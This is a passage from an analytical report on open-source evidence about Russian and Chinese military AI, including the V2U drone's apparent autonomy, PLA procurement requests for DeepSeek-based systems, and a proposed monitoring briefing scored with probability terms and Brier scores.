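The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody controls the drone after launch. It doesn't show that the drone chooses its own targets, because a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The evidence for target selection is that the V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds objects in images. The computer could also be there for navigation, but a program for finding objects would be of little use to a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates.

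CSIS writes that the drone recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That doesn't quite fit with YOLOv5, which normally labels the objects it finds, for example as a car or a person. A list of the labels the Russians used would help to show whether a V2U can tell a tank from a bus, but CSIS doesn't give one.

The most alarming evidence comes from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the drones selecting targets and deciding as a group. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. Later wreckage suggests V2Us flying without an operator, but it probably came from a different version of the drone. The evidence may therefore not show that any one version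 selected targets without an operator.

The evidence for swarming is even weaker. CSIS suggests that V2Us may use the distinctive markings on their wings to recognise one another. It says it can't confirm this, but writes in the next paragraph that "this allows six or seven drones to fly in formation". The report's picture of the V2U is AI-generated. CSIS labels it clearly, but if someone copies it without the label, readers could mistake it for a photograph of the drone.

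The links in CSIS's case study of the Russian V2U drone lead to Ukrainian military intelligence's website on captured equipment, Ukrainian defence news sites, an American journal reporting Ukrainian findings, a Ukrainian specialist's Telegram channel, several videos and the makers' pages for the electronics. None appears to lead to a Russian official document. The physical evidence is good because other experts could examine the same parts. But most of the reports originate with Ukrainians, who have an interest in showing that Western chips end up in Russian weapons, and CSIS doesn't say how many drones they examined.

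Several experts are more cautious. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reported in June 2026 that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry known as "Flash", thinks AI that chooses a target and decides to attack is still in early combat testing on both sides. He presumably knows the V2U well, since the Telegram channel among CSIS's sources on the drone appears to be his. But he was speaking mainly about the much larger Shahed type, and the same few V2Us could be described as either in "combat testing" or "fielded". An expert interviewed by UNN in September 2026 also thought it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons.

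McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* is less cautious than CSIS, stating that Russia "fielded a fully autonomous UAV in early 2025". This omits CSIS's "likely" and dates the autonomy to before the summer drones, which still had modems. McAuliffe describes a Russian strike in July 2026 that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as "partial autonomy", because people picked the general area and software picked the exact point. But someone also has to decide where to send a V2U, and its short range limits what it can find there.

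Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "autonomous" means. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The V2U from late 2025 probably meets that definition, and the drone used in Zaporizhzhia may meet it too, depending on how large an area its software could choose targets from. "Fully autonomous" suggests a weapon that needs no people at all, and nobody has shown that Russia has one.

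By contrast, CSIS found in its study of command and control, which draws on military journals, that Russian doctrine gives AI a supporting role and leaves authority with human commanders. The V2U doesn't strictly contradict this, because it is a munition and the journals discuss headquarters. But a reader who followed only the journals in 2025 would have had little warning of the V2U. *OE Watch* gave a similar impression in its item on Kuzyakin, the drone maker who saw no place for AI "terminators". By the date of that issue, 31 December, the Ukrainians had recovered V2Us without modems.

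### Collecting a trace and recognising it

The Army's analysts had information on the V2U. The first reference in the CRINK Alliance Project's report, dated 16 December 2025, is a June article with "V2U autonomous loitering munition" in its title. The report mentions target recognition and swarming in general terms, but its text never names the drone or suggests that Russia might have taken people out of the decision to strike. It concludes that Russia's AI sector is lagging. That may be right, since Russia can be behind in AI research and still put a cheap, dangerous program in a drone. But someone had found the public trace, and the report left out what it meant for human control.

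The same report describes Russia's military culture as resistant to innovation from below. But volunteers first built the Molniya in their garages, and the state then paid to mass-produce it. An analyst who expected new weapons to come only from ministries and large manufacturers would have been slow to take the Molniya seriously.

Texts can provide early leads if someone knows which ones to follow. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) traces the career of Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. In 2022 he spoke publicly about cameras for drones, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for automatically recognising military equipment and for guiding aircraft. The connection is easy to trace once the danger is known, but in 2022 an analyst would have had to pick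 his talk out of many others on computer vision, most of which probably led to nothing.

### What Chinese military authors write about unreliable AI

Analysts who study China have no shot-down PLA drones to take apart, so they depend much more on texts, some of which are surprisingly frank. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these 59, engineers and researchers in the arms industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

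Many of the authors distrust the technology. They complain that nobody can properly explain how a neural network reaches its answers, that an enemy can fool it with specially altered inputs, and that it can't distinguish combatants from civilians. Some worry that people will lose control of AI systems or trust them too much, and that a false alarm could start or escalate a war. Others point to the risks of using unexplainable AI in nuclear command or early warning.

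They also complain about the PLA itself. It hasn't fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training software, and exercises are a poor substitute. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy say some military data exists only on paper. Several authors want better testing, but they doubt that anyone could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in a war. They want each component tested alone and then as part of a larger system, because a drone that behaves well alone may not do so in a swarm.

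Bresnick's sample doesn't show how common these worries are. To find articles, he searched titles and abstracts for AI or machine learning together with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and for AI together with "weapon". People who write about strategic stability usually write about dangers, so the search probably favoured worried authors. His appendix prints the Chinese word for "deterrence", 威慑, in the rows for "nuclear weapons". This may be a misprint, but if those were his actual search terms, he never searched for nuclear weapons by name.

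CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* highlights Bresnick's statement that many Chinese experts fear rapid, uncontrollable and even nuclear escalation. The statement draws on the same review, so it isn't separate evidence.

There are good reasons to doubt that these fears will make the PLA more careful. Despite their misgivings, the authors generally favour building the weapons, which they see as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Many of their worries are also about performance, and an engineer who complains that a weapon misidentifies its targets may want a better neural network rather than a person with the power to stop it. Some even recommend more autonomy so that weapons can keep working when communications are jammed or slow, which is also the advantage of a drone without a modem.

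Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the PLA, and he warns that even the PLA's own researchers may not know about its latest systems. He also finds that these authors' doubts largely match those of the US Defense Department, which has kept buying military AI. CNA found in 2021 that many Russian experts wanted to keep an operator involved, and the V2U appeared about four years later.

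Complaints in journals may be more useful for predicting what the PLA will try to fix. The writers ask for shared testing standards, standard datasets and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, all of which could appear in later tenders. If the PLA ordered large numbers of autonomous weapons and these tenders never appeared, that would be some evidence that it had not acted on the complaints, although it might be testing in secret.

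### How late the reader learns

Even when an analyst collects and understands a trace, the news can take a long time to reach readers. The delays below run from the event, or from the last date the data covers, to publication.

| Event or end of data | Date | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzyakin's article appears | 5 September 2025 | *OE Watch*, file dated 31 December 2025 | 117 days |
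| Ukrainians recover V2Us without modems | October and November 2025 | CSIS, April 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| PLA unit asks for a cyber range that works with DeepSeek | March 2025 | McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026 | About 13 months |
| Last requests in CSET's "wish list" study | 31 December 2024 | February 2026 | About 14 months |
| Last articles in Bresnick's review | December 2022 | June 2024 | About 18 months |

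These are the shortest possible delays for the two collections. CSET's study of requests covers documents from 1 January 2023 onward, so the oldest were more than three years old when the study came out.

PLA units moved much faster than this in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and the unit in Anhui published its request in March, so the unit took between 40 and 70 days to notice DeepSeek's models, decide what to do with them and write a tender. It may have taken somewhat longer if it started with one of the company's earlier models. Even so, *OE Watch* took 117 days to publish a translated excerpt from a newspaper article, and CSET's 14 months were at least six times as long as the estimated 40 to 70 days.

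CSET spent much of the delay sorting and checking, and a hurried version would have contained more mistakes. Haver's report on generative AI in the PLA, published in 2025, didn't take as long, so the delay comes from how a publisher works and isn't a fixed limit on open sources.

A delay matters more when the subject changes quickly. A report on testing standards may still be accurate after 14 months, because committees revise standards slowly. For a wartime drone, even the 117 days that *OE Watch* took could be too long. With that delay, an article published on 1 July 2025 that correctly described the modem in the V2U would have reached readers on 26 October, the same month that the Ukrainians were recovering V2Us without a modem.

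## How a briefing would have to be built to track change

To track change, a briefing's editors would have to ask the same questions at set intervals and compare the answers with a baseline. The briefing would be duller to read, and most entries would report no change. But if the editors chose each item because it was interesting, the briefing would track change poorly even if it came out within a week of every event. Suppose the January issue covers a Chinese drone swarm, the April issue a Russian testing standard and the July issue a tender for deepfake software. A reader of all three can't tell whether Chinese swarms have advanced since January, because the editors didn't check again.

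In their study of PLA requests, Probasco and colleagues call for sustained monitoring of open sources to detect shifts in the PLA's priorities and early signs that it is using a system. Their study would make a poor baseline for that monitoring because it doesn't count requests by task.

### What to add

Editors would first need a fixed list of indicators, which they keep for several years. It might include questions like these:

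- Has anyone recovered a new type of drone that has no way to communicate with an operator?
- How many PLA requests name a general-purpose model for controlling weapons or vehicles, and how many requests did the analyst search?
- Do tenders for unmanned weapons ask for a way to stop an attack?
- Has any official text changed what it requires about human approval of strikes?

The list guards against choosing items because they are interesting, since an editor has to answer every question even in a quiet quarter. It should also ask how many documents the analyst searched. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that dozens of PLA procurement documents called for tools based on DeepSeek's models over about six months of 2025. It also says the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million over the same period. Many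 of those notices are presumably unrelated to software, so the number of software notices would be a better comparison, but either figure would help a reader interpret "dozens".

A fixed list of questions will miss things nobody thought of. A list written in 2020 would probably not have asked about language models. The editors could leave room in each issue for developments the questions don't cover and add new questions once a year, but they shouldn't reword the old ones, or the answers will stop being comparable.

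When an analyst looks for changes and finds none, the briefing should print "no change seen" and say where the analyst looked, so that readers can judge how much weight to give that result. An entry might read, "No change seen. We searched 3,100 requests but could not open two of the nine websites."

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets standards for intelligence analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the directive, recurring reports should note changes in their judgements but needn't confirm that a judgement has stayed the same. That is sensible for a daily crisis report, whose readers can assume that a large staff is watching, but it would be a bad rule for a quarterly briefing with three analysts.

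Every headline in a briefing should also begin with the stage of adoption, such as "Requested". Journalists could still ignore the word, but they would have to delete it from the headline. This label would have helped with The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which covers a magazine article that the CSET researchers based on PLA requests. The headline is accurate because a request shows what the PLA wants, but the text says the PLA "is testing" AI for unmanned combat vehicles, target acquisition and other uses. IBTimes UK went further with a headline calling DeepSeek China's "secret weapon" in an arms race, though its article acknowledges that nobody knows whether the PLA ever received some robot dogs it had requested.

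A briefing would need to archive its original sources so that readers could check its claims. When Reuters looked into Jamestown's findings, it saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, but it couldn't verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to the version of the story carried by BusinessWorld. The remaining tenders were probably real, and saved copies would have let Reuters confirm that.

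An editor who doesn't want to publish a sensitive document can still publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes. If the editor releases the document five years later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it's the same file. The hash doesn't show that the PLA wrote the document, so someone outside the publisher, such as a university library, should also see a copy at the start.

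A second translator would catch errors like writing "will" where the original means "should". They should work from the original without seeing the first translation or the commentary, since people tend to agree with a translation they have just read. They would only need to translate the few sentences on which the commentary depends. If the two versions differ, the briefing can print both.

Even good translators will get some things wrong, and other writers will repeat the mistakes. A public log of corrections would give those writers a place to check. Each entry would state the original claim, what was wrong with it, and when the editor found out. The log would also show when an analyst moved a system back a stage, say from "fielded" to "tested". Keeping a log would make an honest publisher look less reliable than one that never admits a mistake, but a log that is still empty after three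 years should worry readers more than a full one.

Finally, a briefing would have to link each text to other kinds of evidence, because documents seldom show more than a contract. Company records are often the easiest to add. Jamestown reports that a private firm, Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, won one of the biggest contracts in its study. The firm's defence contracts appear to be for AI hardware, built mainly around Huawei chips. A reader told only of a "DeepSeek contract" might think the PLA had bought a weapon, when it may have bought servers. Captured equipment and satellite images are also worth adding where they exist.

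Satellite images may become harder for analysts to get. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) wants to enforce restrictions on commercial satellite companies with government contracts that publicly release sensitive images that could harm national security. If "sensitive" is read broadly, the restrictions could cover images like those that revealed China's missile silos.

### Probability words and the Brier score

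Directive 203 is more useful on uncertainty. It gives analysts two sets of words, each tied to a range of probabilities.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
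| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms and requires those who do to explain that the terms mean the same thing. "Possible" and "may" aren't in the table. Almost anything is possible, so an analyst who writes that China "may" field autonomous swarms can never be wrong.

Analysts must also keep likelihood apart from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst might give a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads with high confidence, and the same chance to a PLA purchase with low confidence because they know almost nothing about it. The directive doesn't allow a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since "high confidence that it is likely" is easy to misread as "very likely".

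The ranges are too wide for scoring. "Unlikely" covers both 21% and 44%, and someone planning for a dangerous event would want to know which. A briefing could print the word and a number together and then calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

**Brier score = sum of (forecast − outcome)² ÷ number of forecasts**

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Here are three invented forecasts for a single year.

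| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new PLA request names a general-purpose model for controlling aircraft | 70% (likely) | Happened | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Russia publishes a rule on human approval of drone strikes | 30% (unlikely) | Did not happen | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Ukrainian technicians report a new drone type with no radio link | 90% (very likely) | Did not happen | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

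The three squared differences add up to 0.99, so the score is 0.33. The analyst was on the right side of 50% in two of the three forecasts but still did worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by writing 50% every time. This was because the third forecast was overconfident. If it had been 60% instead of 90%, the score would have been 0.18.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone, and a low score can overstate an analyst's skill. If only 5% of a briefing's indicators change in a typical quarter, someone who forecasts a 5% chance of change for every indicator will score about 0.05 without reading any documents. Editors should therefore publish this baseline score next to their own.

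A harder problem is that analysts can only score a forecast if they can see the outcome. They can forecast whether a tender will appear and check a year later. But if they forecast that a PLA unit will stop requiring approval for each strike, the answer may never become public. A briefing could become very good at predicting tenders without anyone knowing how well it predicts changes in human control. It should report how many of its forecasts it could never settle, since those may include the ones its readers care about most.

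### A model entry

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported a PLA request for a DeepSeek-based system to command several unmanned vehicles. The request is a good test of the format because it sounds alarming and outsiders know very little about it. An entry might look like this.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Headline | Requested: a DeepSeek-based command system for a group of unmanned vehicles |
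| Source | PLA request, reported by McFaul and Bresnick on 20 April 2026 without its date, buyer or a link |
| Original words | An "unmanned [vehicle] cluster"; Chinese text not seen |
| What it shows | At least one PLA buyer wanted a DeepSeek model in such a system |
| What it does not show | Whether anyone supplied it, whether it works, whether the vehicles are armed, what the model would decide |
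| Judgement | It is very unlikely (about 10%) that an ordinary PLA unit was using such a system to direct armed vehicles in April 2026 |
| Confidence | Low, because outsiders have seen only a phrase from one document |
| Would raise the estimate | An award notice; a maintenance or training contract for a named unit; footage from an ordinary unit |
| Would lower it | A cancelled tender; a PLA report that a trial failed |
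| Forecast to score | By 31 December 2027, a public award notice will name a supplier for a system of this kind: 35% (unlikely) |
| Change since baseline | None can be given; this is the first entry |
| Archive | No copy held |

The 10% is a judgement, and another analyst might reasonably say 3% or 20%. It is low because many of the PLA's AI requests look like small experiments, and because "an ordinary unit", "armed" and "using" must all be true. The award notice is better for scoring because anyone can look for it. If none appears, the estimate should fall only a little, because the PLA may not publish every award.

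The most important missing detail is what the model would do. It might turn an operator's spoken order into instructions for each vehicle, summarise what the vehicles' cameras had seen, or decide which vehicle attacks which target. Only the last use would give the model a decision that matters for human control. Some Chinese military researchers have evidently considered that use, since Jamestown cites technical writing which warns that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gives unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, including over-aggressive target assignments. The warning doesn't show that this buyer wanted the model to assign targets, but it is a good reason to look for the specification. If the specification required an operator to confirm each target, the request would be much less worrying.

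A second translator would also need to check the original wording. The square brackets show that the American researchers added "vehicle", so the Chinese text may refer only to an "unmanned cluster", which could mean aircraft, boats or ground robots. If the word for "cluster" is *jiqun* (集群), it could equally be translated as "swarm", and a headline about an AI-commanded swarm would get much more attention than one about a cluster.

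The request can't predate DeepSeek's first models, which came out in late 2023, and it probably followed the excitement over R1 in January 2025. That date range is too vague to establish a trend. Until CSET releases the date, the entry can serve as a baseline only for what outsiders knew in April 2026.

### Who could do the work

Morris, writing in War on the Rocks in July 2026, wants the American government to bring back public translation. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, the successor to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, still collects foreign texts, but hardly anyone outside government can use its collection. Morris would move the work out of the CIA and create a "National Foreign Information Repository" at the Library of Congress, which already runs large digital archives, deals with foreign rights holders and restricts access to some collections.

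Morris argues that commercial databases are not enough, because many universities and small think tanks can't afford them and companies have little reason to collect obscure PLA journals. Copyright helped to end the old public service, but he says the new one could offer excerpts, summaries and limited distribution instead of republishing whole works. He accepts that machines now translate Chinese cheaply, but argues that people are still needed to judge how important an author or a journal is. The CIA may not want to give the service up, so Congress would have to pass a law.

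The repository would provide translation and a lasting archive, which a small publisher struggles to pay for. Someone else would still have to choose the indicators and score the forecasts. Access is the weak point of the plan. Morris would admit vetted public universities, non-profit organisations and established think tanks, though he later also mentions journalists and allied partners. An independent blogger might not get in, and several of the errors in this field came to light because persistent outsiders looked for them.

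Congress is considering something narrower. The House committee passed its fiscal 2027 intelligence bill on 20 July 2026. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the bill would require intelligence agencies to tell Congress how much they spend on open-source work and how many people do it, and would provide for an evaluation of how AI could help with collection. It is also meant to make agencies share more open-source material with one another. *OSINT Keeps Expanding. Washington Is Still Catching Up*, in the newsletter safehousebriefing (2026), calls this reform "without an OSINT institution". Neither the House committee's summary of its bill nor the Senate committee's section-by-section account of its own mentions a public translation service.

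The House tried larger changes a year earlier, but they didn't survive into the final law. Intelligence Online's *Washington's OSINT reform under threat from agencies* (2025) reported that several agencies were working to amend a plan to streamline purchases of commercial data. Defense One (2025) reported that companies that sell such data and analysis, including Babel Street, signed letters asking Congress to keep the open-source measures. These companies may be right that agencies neglect public information, but they also stood to gain customers from the measures, and a free public archive might benefit some of them less.

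Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would also write analytic standards into law and make agencies use Directive 203's probability terms. But it applies to products that combine several types of intelligence, so a briefing based only on public sources would probably fall outside it. Section 604 would stop one intelligence fund from supporting joint analysis with think tanks that take money from foreign governments other than America's Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A think tank with a grant from Japan or Germany would lose that fund's support. The bill would also repeal the law behind the agencies' Foreign Languages Program, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Agencies could still employ linguists,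 but the repeal would be an odd choice if Congress wants them to read more foreign texts.

In principle, there is money for such a briefing. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* lists $78.1 billion for national intelligence and $31 billion for military intelligence in fiscal 2026, with requests of about $82 billion and $50 billion for the following year. These totals don't show how much pays for reading public sources. Congress would learn that amount under the House bill, but the public might not.

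By mid-November 2026 the outlook for new legislation was poor. Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defence authorization act, which was still unsettled. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecast that Democrats would take over both chambers in January and described a growing risk that the Pentagon would spend the year on stopgap funding, which usually delays new programmes. The next shutdown deadline was 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets will lapse. A university or think tank could start a small monitoring series sooner than the government, if it had funding for more than a year or two.

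### Cost, false precision and the arms race

The cost of a small version is modest. If a briefing has 20 indicators and checking each takes two days a quarter, the checks take 160 working days a year. Second translations and the corrections log might add 40 days, for a total of 200, or roughly one full-time analyst. These figures are guesses and leave out satellite images and database subscriptions. Morris calls his much larger proposal "relatively low-cost" but gives no figure.

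Keeping the series going may be harder than starting it, because funders like discoveries and a report with 17 entries of "no change seen" looks like a poor return on a grant. But an eighteenth entry that does report a change is much more informative if the same team has checked the same sources for five years. Cancelling the project after two years would waste much of the money already spent.

The objection about false precision is partly right. A figure of 35% looks like a measurement, and readers may forget that it is an analyst's quick judgment. But the word "unlikely" rests on the same judgment, and it hides the disagreement between an analyst who means 21% and one who means 44%. Numerical forecasts can also be scored, so an analyst whose 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time will eventually have to notice. Claims that nobody will ever be able to settle can't be scored, and for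 these a range such as 5–20% is more honest than a single figure.

The most serious objection is that steady reporting on Chinese military AI could contribute to an arms race, even if each entry is careful. American officials could use a request for an AI-commanded cluster as a reason to build one, and Chinese officials could then cite the American programme.

The people who compile the evidence may also want to influence policy with it. McFaul and Bresnick published their article two days before a House committee was due to discuss tighter controls on chip exports to China. They say they aren't assessing particular bills, but they use the PLA's requests to argue for limiting China's access to American computing power. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which were already under export control. In July 2024, a unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer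 and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia chips.

Like the earlier chip requests, these show demand, but they are weaker evidence for controls because they don't show how much the PLA would suffer without the chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many of the documents call for domestic technology, and new controls can't take back models the PLA has already downloaded. The argument for controls could still be right. A monitoring series would help test it by publishing two counts every quarter, one of requests for American chips and one of requests that insist on Chinese ones, and leaving the case for controls to a separate article.

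The same group's evidence has also supported a less confrontational policy. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China on the responsible use of decision-support systems, because relying too heavily on these systems could lead to miscalculation. They also think monitoring helps to "right-size" the challenge from China, which should sometimes mean lowering estimates of it. An entry that lists a capability as "Requested" and then reports "no change seen" for four quarters would give a nervous official less reason for alarm than an article about a secret weapon.

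Monitoring won't always reassure people. If analysts found good evidence that the PLA had stopped requiring a person to approve strikes, some American officers would want to do the same. No briefing format can prevent that, and hiding the evidence wouldn't remove the danger. A briefing could at least cover the same questions for American forces, in a column beside the PLA's. The Senate bill would require reports on how intelligence agencies use AI in lethal targeting, labels on AI outputs that inform it, and research on how their use of AI could cause inadvertent escalation. Most of the findings would go to congressional committees, so the American column would also have gaps, which a fair briefing would show.

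Morris's strongest argument for public translation is that governments act on what they believe about each other, and shared texts make some false beliefs easier to correct. An ally without access to American secrets could check a public entry for itself. A Chinese diplomat who thought an American briefing had misread a tender could produce the rest of the document, which is impossible when the claim rests on classified intelligence. Beijing might prefer to delete the tender and say nothing. But in talks about decision-support systems, American officials could cite a public tender without exposing a spy or an intercept. Chinese readers could check the original without access to Morris's repository, but they would need an exact reference, which the DeepSeek request doesn't yet have.
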